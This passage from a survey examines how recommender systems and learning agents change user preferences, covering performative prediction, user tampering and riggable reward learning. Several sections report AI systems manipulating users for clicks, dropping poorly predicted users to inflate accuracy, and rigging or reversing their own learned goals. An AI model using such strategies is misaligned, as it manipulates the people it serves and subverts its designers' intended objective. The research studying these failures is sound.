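Opinions can be unstable even exactly at this threshold. Suppose the service minimises (u − 3x)², which expands to an objective of this type. The best recommendation, u, is then three times as extreme as the user's opinion, x. In the paper's model, an opinion not anchored by a network or prior beliefs would grow without limit in response.

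Above the threshold, there may be no best policy. In one of the paper's examples, an opinion x fades at a rate of 1 unless the service sustains it with an input v, and the service tries to minimise the total of v² − x². If it lets the opinion fade at a slower rate r, the total is (−1 + r/2) times the square of the starting opinion. A rate of 0.1 gives −0.95 and a rate of 0.01 gives −0.995, so a slower positive rate always gives a lower total. But if the opinion never fades, v² always equals x² and the total is 0, so no rate is best.

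These results depend on opinions and recommendations that can become arbitrarily extreme, but a real catalogue would limit both. The paper also assumes the service observes every opinion and knows how users influence one another. The failures therefore come from the objective, and better estimates of the users would not prevent them.

### Boredom and evidence from psychology

These models largely assume that showing users an item makes them like it more. People also get bored, and Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom reverses this effect, so that repeating an item lowers its ratings. Boredom keeps tastes from becoming extreme, but it can mislead a recommender in another way.

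Suppose a listener's liking for jazz starts at 0.8, falls by a tenth of its value with every jazz track, and recovers by a tenth of the gap to 0.8 in every round without one. The listener's liking for folk stays at 0.5. The service predicts that the next rating of each genre will equal the last one, and plays the genre with the higher prediction. The jazz ratings are 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.47, and then the service switches to folk. After twenty rounds of folk, the liking for jazz is back at about 0.75. The service still predicts 0.47 for jazz and 0.5 for folk, so it never plays jazz again and gets no new rating that would correct its prediction.

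To choose between such assumptions, Curmei and colleagues propose starting from effects that psychologists have measured. They give formulas for three:

- **Mere exposure:** people come to like what they encounter often. The taste moves a fixed share of the way towards each recommended item, even a disliked one.
- **Operant conditioning:** people do more of what has rewarded them. The taste moves towards items that turn out better than past ratings led the user to expect, and away from items that turn out worse.
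- **Hedonic adaptation:** changes in happiness fade. The taste returns to a fixed baseline, whatever the service recommends.

None of the three, alone or combined, makes tastes grow without limit. Curmei and colleagues use this to criticise Jiang and colleagues, whose model predicts unlimited interest. The criticism is partly about the choice of scale, since Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneration means that interest approaches one end. But a user who ends up clicking on an item practically every time is implausible on any scale.

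Effect sizes vary a lot between experiments. In one that Curmei and colleagues cite, each additional exposure to a product shape raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. The hedonic adaptation formula doesn't describe this kind of boredom well, because it returns the listener's whole taste to its baseline instead of reducing their liking for one song.

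A formula based on an established psychological effect can still be unrealistic. In simulations of operant conditioning with a recommender that always picks the top-scoring item, the user's interest in one item grows until expectations are high. A slight disappointment then shifts the user's preferences away from the item, ratings fall further below expectations, and interest drops to almost nothing before building up again in another direction. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They suggest checking the predictions against data from deployed recommenders, but did not do so.

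A service's ordinary log may be little help with that check. Suppose each exposure moves a taste a tenth of the way towards the item, and compare this with Dean and Morgenstern's rule at a step size of 0.1. After twenty showings of one item, the affinities are:

| Initial affinity | Towards liked items, away from disliked ones | Mere exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | −0.97 | 0.82 |

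The two rules give almost the same result for a liked item, so noisy ratings would barely distinguish them. They give opposite results for a disliked item, but a service designed to get high ratings has no reason to show someone a disliked item twenty times.

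## A model retrained on people who react to it

Dean and Morgenstern could recover a user's original taste because they knew exactly how each recommendation changes it. A real service rarely knows this. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced a theory of retraining that needs only a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

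Suppose a news service predicts the average interest in a topic, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the topic more space when the prediction is higher. Interest then turns out to be

0.2 + 0.6 × predicted interest

Without any coverage, interest is 0.2, so the service starts by predicting 0.2. It gives the topic some space, and interest rises to 0.32. After retraining, the service predicts 0.32, and interest rises to 0.392. The next values are 0.435 and 0.461, and the gap to 0.5 shrinks by 40 percent each time. At 0.5 the prediction is accurate, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and retraining changes nothing, even though interest without the service would still be 0.2.

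### Why the loop settles

Perdomo and colleagues say that the data have sensitivity ε if any change in the model's parameters moves the distribution of the data by at most ε times the size of the change. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is how far the data points must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, raising the prediction by 0.1 raises interest by 0.06, so the sensitivity is 0.6.

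Whether repeated retraining converges also depends on two properties of the loss, the penalty for errors that training minimises. Its strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Its smoothness β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining on the latest data converges to a single model if ε is below γ/β. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so γ/β is 1.

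The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart:

1. The data they cause differ by at most εd.
2. This difference changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεd.
3. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ.

Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the example, the factor is 0.6, and seven retrainings move the prediction from 0.2 to within 0.01 of 0.5. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. With a factor of 0.95, closing the same gap would take 67 retrainings.

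### The stable prediction can be the worst one

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data the current model causes, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data its own deployment would cause. A service can check stability with its current data, but not optimality, because it hasn't seen how people would react to other models.

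The stable prediction and the one with the lowest expected loss can be far apart. Suppose the service now predicts clicks. Each reader clicks with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is the prediction, and the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none). The stable prediction is again 0.5. But the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is 0.25 at the stable prediction and lower everywhere else. It is lowest, at 0.2, when p is 0 or 1. If the service predicts 0.5, each reader is equally likely to click or not. If it predicts 1, the topic gets so much space that 80 percent of readers click, and the service is wrong about one reader in five.

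Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can happen even to predictors that pass very demanding tests of accuracy on the outcomes they cause. The 2020 paper does show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This limit is only useful if the sensitivity is small. In the click example the limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, which is half the range of possible predictions.

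Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, distinguish two ways to predict well. A platform can learn how people behave now or steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An optimal model may do both, so it isn't necessarily closer than a stable model to what people would want without the system. In the click example, a prediction of 1 is optimal but further than the stable prediction from the uninfluenced value of 0.2.

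### When people react too strongly

People may also avoid what a service pushes. Suppose interest is 1 − 1.5 × predicted interest. The stable prediction is 0.4, but the sensitivity is 1.5, above the limit. If the service starts at 0.42, its predictions are 0.42, 0.37, 0.45, 0.33, 0.50, 0.25, 0.63, 0.06 and 0.91. Each is 1.5 times as far from 0.4 as the one before, on the opposite side. Since interest can't fall below 0, the service ends up alternating between predicting 0 when interest is 1 and predicting 1 when interest is 0.

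Some loops have no stable point. If interest is 1 when the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, no prediction can come true. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common where people act on cutoffs. For example, a school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the model can greatly change a student's outcome, so the data's sensitivity to the model has no finite bound.

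The limit on sensitivity is a worst-case condition, and some loops above it still converge. But as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the sensitivity is too high or the loss lacks either of the two required properties. Several papers from 2026 look for guarantees beyond this limit.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, consider data that come partly from sources the model doesn't affect. If half the data in the oscillating example came from such a source, the factor of 1.5 would fall to 0.75 and the loop would converge. If the outside source drifts, the stable point moves and retraining follows it. Lee and Zrnic proved that the total loss exceeds that of the stable points by an amount at most proportional to the sum of the initial error and the distance the stable point travels.

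Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which divides every retrained prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the oscillating example converges, but to a prediction of 0.29, only half the true interest of 0.57 at that prediction. Hardt aims to recover the relative strength of what he calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If all topics respond equally strongly to predictions, the final predictions are proportional to the uninfluenced interest, and a ranking based on them is correct.

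If feedback strength differs between topics, the ranking can be wrong even without a penalty. A topic with an uninfluenced interest of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.6 ends at an interest of 0.5. Another with an uninfluenced interest of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.2 ends at 0.375, although people would prefer it to the first topic without the service's influence.

Farina and Perdomo retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the oscillating example, the predictions are then 0.42, 0.37, 0.408 and 0.401, and they settle at 0.4. If the service then picks at random among all the models it has produced, this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture caused. The proof requires conditions on the loss but none on how people respond. The guarantee matters because finding a single stable model above the limit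 can be computationally intractable. However, since it holds however people respond, it doesn't help the service find out how they actually do.

### When people react slowly

So far, people have reacted only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the reaction also depend on the population's present state. For example, interest in the next round might be

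0.1 + 0.5 × present interest + 0.3 × predicted interest

If the service keeps its prediction fixed, interest settles at 0.2 + 0.6 × predicted interest, as in the first example. If it retrains every round, the prediction equals the present interest, so the next interest is 0.1 + 0.8 × present interest. The loop still converges to 0.5, but the distance from 0.5 shrinks by 20 percent per round instead of 40.

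Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable pair, a model and a population state that leave each other unchanged, if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Here ε limits how strongly the population's next state responds to both the model and the present state. For squared error, ε must be below 0.5, half the earlier limit. In their example, the next state is 1 + ε × present state + ε × prediction. When the prediction equals the present state, the two effects add up to 2ε, which is below 1 only if ε is below 0.5.

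Memory can also stabilize a loop. Suppose the people who avoid what the service pushes move only halfway to their new level of interest each round. Their next interest is then 0.5 × present interest + 0.5 × (1 − 1.5 × predicted interest). With retraining every round, predicted interest equals present interest, so this simplifies to 0.5 − 0.25 × present interest, and the oscillation quickly dies out. The loop converges even though it fails the condition of Brown and colleagues, which is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary.

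A service can also wait for people to adjust. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study populations in which the influence of old decisions fades by a constant share each round. If 90 percent remains after each round, the service must keep the same decision for 22 rounds before less than 10 percent of the old influence is left. One of their algorithms makes a small random change to its decision, holds it until the population has nearly settled, and uses the resulting loss to choose the direction of the next update. These updates lead towards the optimal point instead of the stable one. In simulations based on San Francisco parking data, the algorithm lowered prices overall and brought occupancy closer to its target.

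An organisation can't easily tell whether any of these guarantees apply to it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a population responds by a fixed rule, let alone to measure its sensitivity.

### Recovering interest without the system

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point don't contradict the model. Very different populations can share the same stable point:

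| Interest without the system | Strength of the feedback | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

All three populations produce the same log while the service predicts 0.5. The factory process had the same ambiguity, since a fixed controller revealed only one combination of the process's two unknowns. The convergence theorem covers all three populations because it concerns only whether predictions match the data they cause.

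The early rounds of retraining contain more information because the predictions are still changing. Hardt shows how to use three consecutive models to estimate the feedback strength and the uninfluenced interest. In the first example, the predictions 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392 rise by 0.12 and then by 0.072. Dividing the second step by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.6, and the uninfluenced interest is 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2. Once the loop has settled, both steps are zero, so the method no longer works.

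The method also fails if the population changes for other reasons. An outside trend that closes 40 percent of the gap to 0.5 every round would produce the same three numbers without any influence from the service. Memory causes errors too. In the example with slow reactions, the predictions of 0.2, 0.26 and 0.308 give a feedback strength of 0.8 and an uninfluenced interest of 0.1, but the true long-run values are 0.6 and 0.2.

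A more dependable approach is to give different people different predictions at the same time. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied cases where a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about. They proved that if a fixed rule computes every prediction from a person's features, the data don't in general identify the effect of the predictions. Two people with the same features always get the same prediction, so the data can't show how similar people respond to different predictions. Randomly varying the predictions solves this, provided the service records them.

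Suppose the service has settled at a prediction of 0.5. It then gives the topic the space for a prediction of 0.4 with a random half of its readers, and the space for 0.6 with the other half. Interest settles at 0.44 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. Dividing the difference of 0.12 by 0.2 gives a feedback strength of 0.6, and extending the line to a prediction of zero gives an uninfluenced interest of 0.2. If the service observes only one click or non-click per reader, it needs about 1,300 readers in each group to estimate the uninfluenced interest to within 0.1, at two standard errors.

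This calculation assumes that the response is linear down to zero. The experiment alone identifies the response only at the predictions it included, so if the response might not be linear, the service has to show some readers nothing on the topic. The experiment also has to run long enough. If people react slowly, as in the example with memory, a one-round test measures a feedback strength of only 0.3.

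Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two ways to identify the effect without randomising. A service that uses a cutoff can compare people just above and just below it. The second way works when the prediction rule is more complicated than the real relationship. For example, if interest would rise in a straight line with age without the predictions, but the predictions follow a curve, any curve in the observed interest must come from the predictions. Both methods can predict outcomes under a very different model only if the effect of the predictions adds to the effect of people's features. In experiments with census data and simulated reactions, including the recorded predictions as an input gave good forecasts for a new model when one of the identification conditions held, but made the forecasts worse when none did.

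Researchers have applied these ideas to public services. Wisconsin's schools use an early-warning system for dropout, and Farina and Perdomo cite a jump in graduation rates at its cutoff as evidence that the predictions affect outcomes. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) applies its error bounds to data from Germany's public employment service, where people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment are more likely to get a place in a training programme. The bounds limit how inaccurate the predictions can be, but they don't estimate how long the same people would have been unemployed without the predictions.

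## A recommender trained for long-run engagement

Most of the recommenders described so far pick whatever looks best at the moment, and any change in their users is a by-product. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most total reward, including reward that arrives much later. If the reward is clicks, the system can increase its total reward by changing its users so that they click more later.

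Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys the reader, which raises the click rate for left-wing articles by a tenth of its value, up to a limit of 75 percent. A service that shows 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing articles first and then 23 left-wing ones, it gets about 18.

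A service that considers only the next click would never show this reader a right-wing article. A service that plans ahead wouldn't either with eight or fewer articles to go, because too few rounds would remain to make up for the lost clicks. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a person with two possible sets of preferences who can't change back. If the average reward per round can be higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the system plans far enough ahead, because the system loses reward once but gains it in every later round.

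### A simulated news service

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a service of this kind. It made 30 recommendations to each of five readers, who ranged from strong left to strong right. Each time, it chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left reader started with click probabilities of 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side gradually raised readers' probability of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75.

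The algorithm had no explicit model of readers' opinions, and its only input was how its recent recommendations had performed. With left-wing readers, it spent most of the first quarter testing their response to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, despite the low click rate, and then it went back to left-wing ones. The centrist reader was the only one it did not treat this way.

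The simulation shows that an algorithm can find such a strategy, but not how often one exists for real readers, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulated readers. They based this effect on studies they cite, in which seeing a lot of content from political opponents made people more polarised. They chose a simple algorithm that provably converges to the best policy. The deep-learning versions that large services need have no such guarantee and might not find the strategy.

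Kasirzadeh and Evans propose separating this behaviour from mere drift by comparing the real world with an imaginary one in which recommendations don't affect preferences. If the same training would produce a different policy there, the system exploits what they call user tampering. The news service meets this definition, since it would gain nothing by showing left-wing readers right-wing articles in the imaginary world.

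The definition also covers some services that don't plan. Suppose a service always plays the genre with the higher click probability. Folk stays at 0.6, while jazz starts at 0.5 and rises with every jazz track, as for the second jazz listener in the introduction. After ten jazz tracks, jazz is at about 0.70, so the service plays it. In the imaginary world, jazz would still be at 0.5, so the service would play folk. The two policies differ, although the service has only followed a change in taste.

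### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

One possible remedy is to reward the system only for the next response. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this can fail. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and revealed if the training method leads the learner to respond to it. Changing the training method can reveal an incentive even if the reward stays the same.

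In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore gets 0.5 more reward per round than one that always defects, but a learner that maximizes only its present reward should defect, as learners with ordinary training did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, many learners cooperated, even when the method compared them on a single round. A learner that cooperates in one round probably also cooperated in the round before, so its current reward tends to be higher and the method copies it. Selection therefore favours learners that behave as if they planned ahead, although none of them does.

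Q-learning, a common algorithm without any such selection, also failed in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore the future. Most of the cooperative actions in its experience followed other cooperative actions, so cooperating looked about as good as defecting. This is the same kind of error as in the heating example from the factory section, where a correlation is mistaken for an effect.

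In another test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and lowers the next round's by the other number's full variance. Ordinary training again did not produce this strategy, and population-based training often did.

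Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learns to predict clicks. Each article at the top of the page increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Such a recommender can improve its accuracy by losing the users it predicts badly. For example, if its predictions are right 90 percent of the time for half of its users and 60 percent of the time for the other half, its accuracy is 75 percent. If the second half leaves, its accuracy rises to 90 percent, even though it predicts no user's clicks better than before.

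Population-based training improved this recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Part of the change came with higher accuracy, but above 60 percent accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Both methods changed the users somewhat, because the simulation made some change unavoidable.

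As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that any investment one learner made would benefit another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, except in small populations with very frequent comparisons. It did not work well for the news recommender.

Even a system that optimizes only for immediate engagement can harm its users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks today but later erodes users' trust in the service. Only a system with a longer horizon will take that loss of trust into account, and this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Extending the horizon therefore removes some incentives for harmful influence and creates others.

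### Predicting how a new policy would change users

Instead of trying to hide the incentive, a service could estimate how a new policy would change its users before deploying it. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to do this, using only logs from earlier policies:

1. The network reads a user's past feeds and choices, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's present preferences.
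2. A fixed choice rule combines this distribution with the next feed to give each item a probability of being the user's choice. The probability increases with the item's share of the feed and with how well it matches the user's preferences.
3. Training adjusts the network until the items that users really chose get high probabilities.

The service can predict the effect of a new policy without observing the user's preferences. It uses the policy to generate a feed, draws a simulated choice from the network's probabilities, adds both to the user's history and repeats. The forecast is the average over many such runs.

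With this, the service can predict how today's users would change from now on, but the old policy may already have changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and a third to simulate how the user would have changed from that starting point under another policy. Starting from preferences alone loses some information, because the user's initial state may also include other things, such as expectations about future feeds.

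Carroll and colleagues use the forecasts to compare the preference shifts a policy would cause with what they call natural shifts. Ideally, natural shifts would be the changes in someone who could see and process all available content. Nobody can, so they use the baseline from the introduction, a service that recommends at random.

### Penalising the change

The training objective starts with engagement, which measures how well the chosen items match the user's current preferences. Carroll and colleagues subtract a penalty if the items would have matched the user's initial preferences less well, and another if they would have matched the "natural" preferences less well. With the weights they used in their experiments, the objective amounts to the sum of the engagement scores under the current, initial and natural preferences.

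The penalty measures the change in preferences only through its effect on engagement. In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between the preference and the item. Suppose a policy has turned someone's preference by 60 degrees and now shows items halfway between the old direction and the new one. Engagement is 0.87 under both preferences, so there is no penalty.

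The simulated users started out with preferences around 130 degrees. They chose more predictably near 80 and 270 degrees, especially the latter, which made high engagement easier to achieve there. Their preferences tended to move towards whatever would suit the feeds they expected to see. With random feeds, most users drifted to the nearer of the two regions. A service that planned ahead drove them to the other one. These are the average totals per user, for policies that trained directly on the simulated users:

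| Policy | Present preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31 percent, but users ended up with items that their original selves would not have liked. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30 percent, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The penalised planner therefore got less engagement than the short-sighted service. The high sum in the last row shows that training achieved its objective. Whether these users were better off depends on whether the sum is a good measure of their welfare.

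A real service couldn't train such a policy on its users without risking the harm it is trying to avoid, so Carroll and colleagues also trained policies on users simulated by their network. Trained this way, the penalised planner achieved a true sum of 15.52, almost as good as before. The network correctly ranked the planners with and without a penalty, but it was much less accurate about the one without, which a designer would most need to be warned about. It estimated that planner's sum at 7.17, when the true value was 3.36.

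### What the logs must contain

The method can predict the effects of a new policy only if earlier policies were varied enough, so it would not work with a log like the always-jazz one. Carroll and colleagues hope that real services have used many different policies over the years.

The simulated logs were unusually informative. In half of them, the service picked at random from a set of feeds, each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80 percent of the time and a random feed otherwise. The service ignored the user's earlier choices in both halves, so the network in effect learned from an experiment. Half of the data also closely resembled the random policy that defines natural shifts. Logs from a service that has personalised every feed contain much less of this random variation.

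The method also depends on having the right choice rule, because the rule determines whether the service infers a shift in preferences from the user's choices. Suppose a user picks jazz over folk with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the user likes jazz and β is how consistently the user follows that preference. Over a year, the share of jazz choices rises from 73 to 88 percent. If β has stayed at 1, then d has doubled from 1 to 2. But the user may instead have become more consistent, with β doubling while d stayed the same.

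When the choice rule was moderately wrong, the network's estimates stayed close to those of an exact calculation with full knowledge of the simulated users. A larger error made the estimates worse. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong rule also predicted choices less well, which could help a service notice the mistake. This would not work in the jazz example, because the two explanations predict the same choices. Their simulation excluded this ambiguity by giving all preferences the same strength, so only their direction could change. They acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences may imply identical choices, though this caused no problems in their tests.

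### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Carroll and colleagues specified the training objective in advance. Other systems learn their goal from people while already acting, so they may be able to influence what they learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed when this is possible.

"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" describes a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to candidate goals, given everything the system has done and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right goal and the system's observations are only evidence about those facts. It is unriggable if no policy can change the goal the system expects to learn, averaged over everything it might observe. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse doesn't always hold.

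Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The child adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is assumed to be easier. Whether the child can influence the goal depends on what it knows about its parents:

- If the parents are sure to agree and either answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
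- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the goal, so there is no fact about the right career that the child discovers.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks its goal by picking a parent.

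Now suppose that asking the mother costs one point. A child who maximises its expected score still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking her is worse for either career, since a future banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a future doctor gets 0 instead of 1. The child accepts a certain loss under every possible goal to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues proved that a system with an unriggable process never does this, but that for every riggable process, some way of reassigning the goals would make it happen.

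A system can also raise its expected score by not learning. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor", and the system has this information. Until it asks one of them, though, it treats each career as equally likely to be right. It therefore goes straight for the banker's reward, and its expected score is 4.9. By the parents' standard, it scores −0.1, while going straight for the doctor's reward would have scored 0.9.

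Making a process unriggable is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the system can reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that the goal is "white wins" is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the system reverses the goal.

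Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by having the system work out what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their example, a system that must maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope within the next hour can write the goal itself. It can't change its goal this way if it must instead maximise the goal that someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

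The equivalent for a recommender would be to serve the taste its user would have had without it. The recommender could not change this target, but it might be unable to infer it, as with the two jazz listeners. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the system already has the relevant probabilities, so this difficulty doesn't arise in their examples.

Fixing the learning process in advance also has a drawback. They note that the process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system runs, so a designer who wants to be able to correct the system later must accept some risk that it will influence the corrections.

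### Which preferences should count?

In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. What Alice would want today if she had never used the assistant is a factual question, which researchers could in principle answer for people like her by giving the assistant to a random half of them. No experiment can settle whether the assistant should serve that preference, her original one or her present one, because that is a question of values.

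Carroll and colleagues separate the two by assuming that the system knows every set of preferences a person could come to have, and how its actions lead to each. Their framework resembles standard reinforcement learning, except that the person's reward function can change along with the rest of the world. They compare eight objectives and find that these conflict even when all the facts are known.

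Bob, from the introduction, hates conspiracy theories until he has seen one. If the system shows him three, his original self would score them at −100 each, or −300 in total. If each self scores its own round, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Bob's final self would score all three at 100 each, or 300. An objective based on final preferences therefore lets the system show a user anything, as long as the user ends up approving. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to chatbots trained on people's approval of their answers.

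A compromise would be to average over the different selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal to weigh a person's past, present and future values. If Bob's three scores count equally, the average is 33, which favours converting him. The conversion becomes a loss if his original self gets more than 40 percent of the weight and the other two scores split the rest evenly.

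Giving all the weight to the original self's preferences doesn't prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without it would do the same, because without its encouragement he would never have become a poet and would still want to be one.

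Another option is to treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those the person would hold after careful reflection and without errors of reasoning. Someone then has to decide what counts as an error. Even if that set is the right one, acting on it may move the person away from it, as in Derek's case.

### Why pleasing every self may mean doing nothing

To avoid choosing between selves, Carroll and colleagues suggest an objective called ParetoUD. A policy qualifies only if every self that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one self without becoming worse for another.

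Doing nothing always qualifies, and it may be the only policy that does. Bob's original self would rather the system do nothing than show him even one conspiracy theory, so that self rules it out. The rule gets stricter as the system becomes more powerful, since every additional self it could create has a veto. For example, if a tutoring system could make a student hate mathematics, the self who hates it could veto the lessons, even if the system would never cause that change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious or make contestable judgements about which influences are acceptable.

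Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that such caution makes the objective trivial, and that influence is unavoidable and often good. Their proposed system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but limits how far and how fast preferences may move compared with a baseline, which for a tutoring system could be a human tutor. The system must also not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences, or put short-term wants into lasting conflict with deeper values. Looking back at the end, the person should not prefer a different course.

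This last condition, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, uses the person's final preferences, so a converted Bob would meet it. The other limits might still protect him, since conspiracy theories would add factual errors. The limit on preference change can miss some changes because the formula compares average preferences. If a policy has an equal chance of turning a centrist into a committed left-winger or a committed right-winger, the average stays in the centre and the formula shows no influence. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and leave open the size of the limits and the choice of baseline.

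Tomašev and colleagues examine the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to their old values. In their model, a user's values move towards what suits current social conditions and towards the assistant's estimate of the user's values. That estimate is an average of the user's past values, so the assistant pulls the user's values back towards earlier ones.

Suppose conditions change at a constant speed. At each step, the user closes 5 percent of the gap to what suits current conditions and 10 percent of the gap to the assistant's picture of them, and the picture closes 10 percent of its gap to the user. In the long run, the user's values are 40 steps out of date, compared with 20 without the assistant. The picture is 50 steps out of date, so it trails the user by only ten steps, however strongly the assistant pulls the user toward it. Users who judge the assistant by how well it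 understands them would therefore not notice that it is holding them back. If the picture closed half of its gap at each step, the user's lag would fall to 24 steps.

The length of the lag is a fact about the model. Tomašev and colleagues call the lag maladaptation because they assume people generally do better when their values fit current conditions. They also recognise that resisting social change can sometimes be morally necessary, in which case the same lag could be a benefit.

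## Feeds on X, Facebook and YouTube: what experiments on real users show

In the models so far, researchers chose how strongly recommendations change people. Field experiments measure this effect by randomly assigning real users to different feeds and comparing their opinions afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the groups' earlier tastes don't differ systematically.

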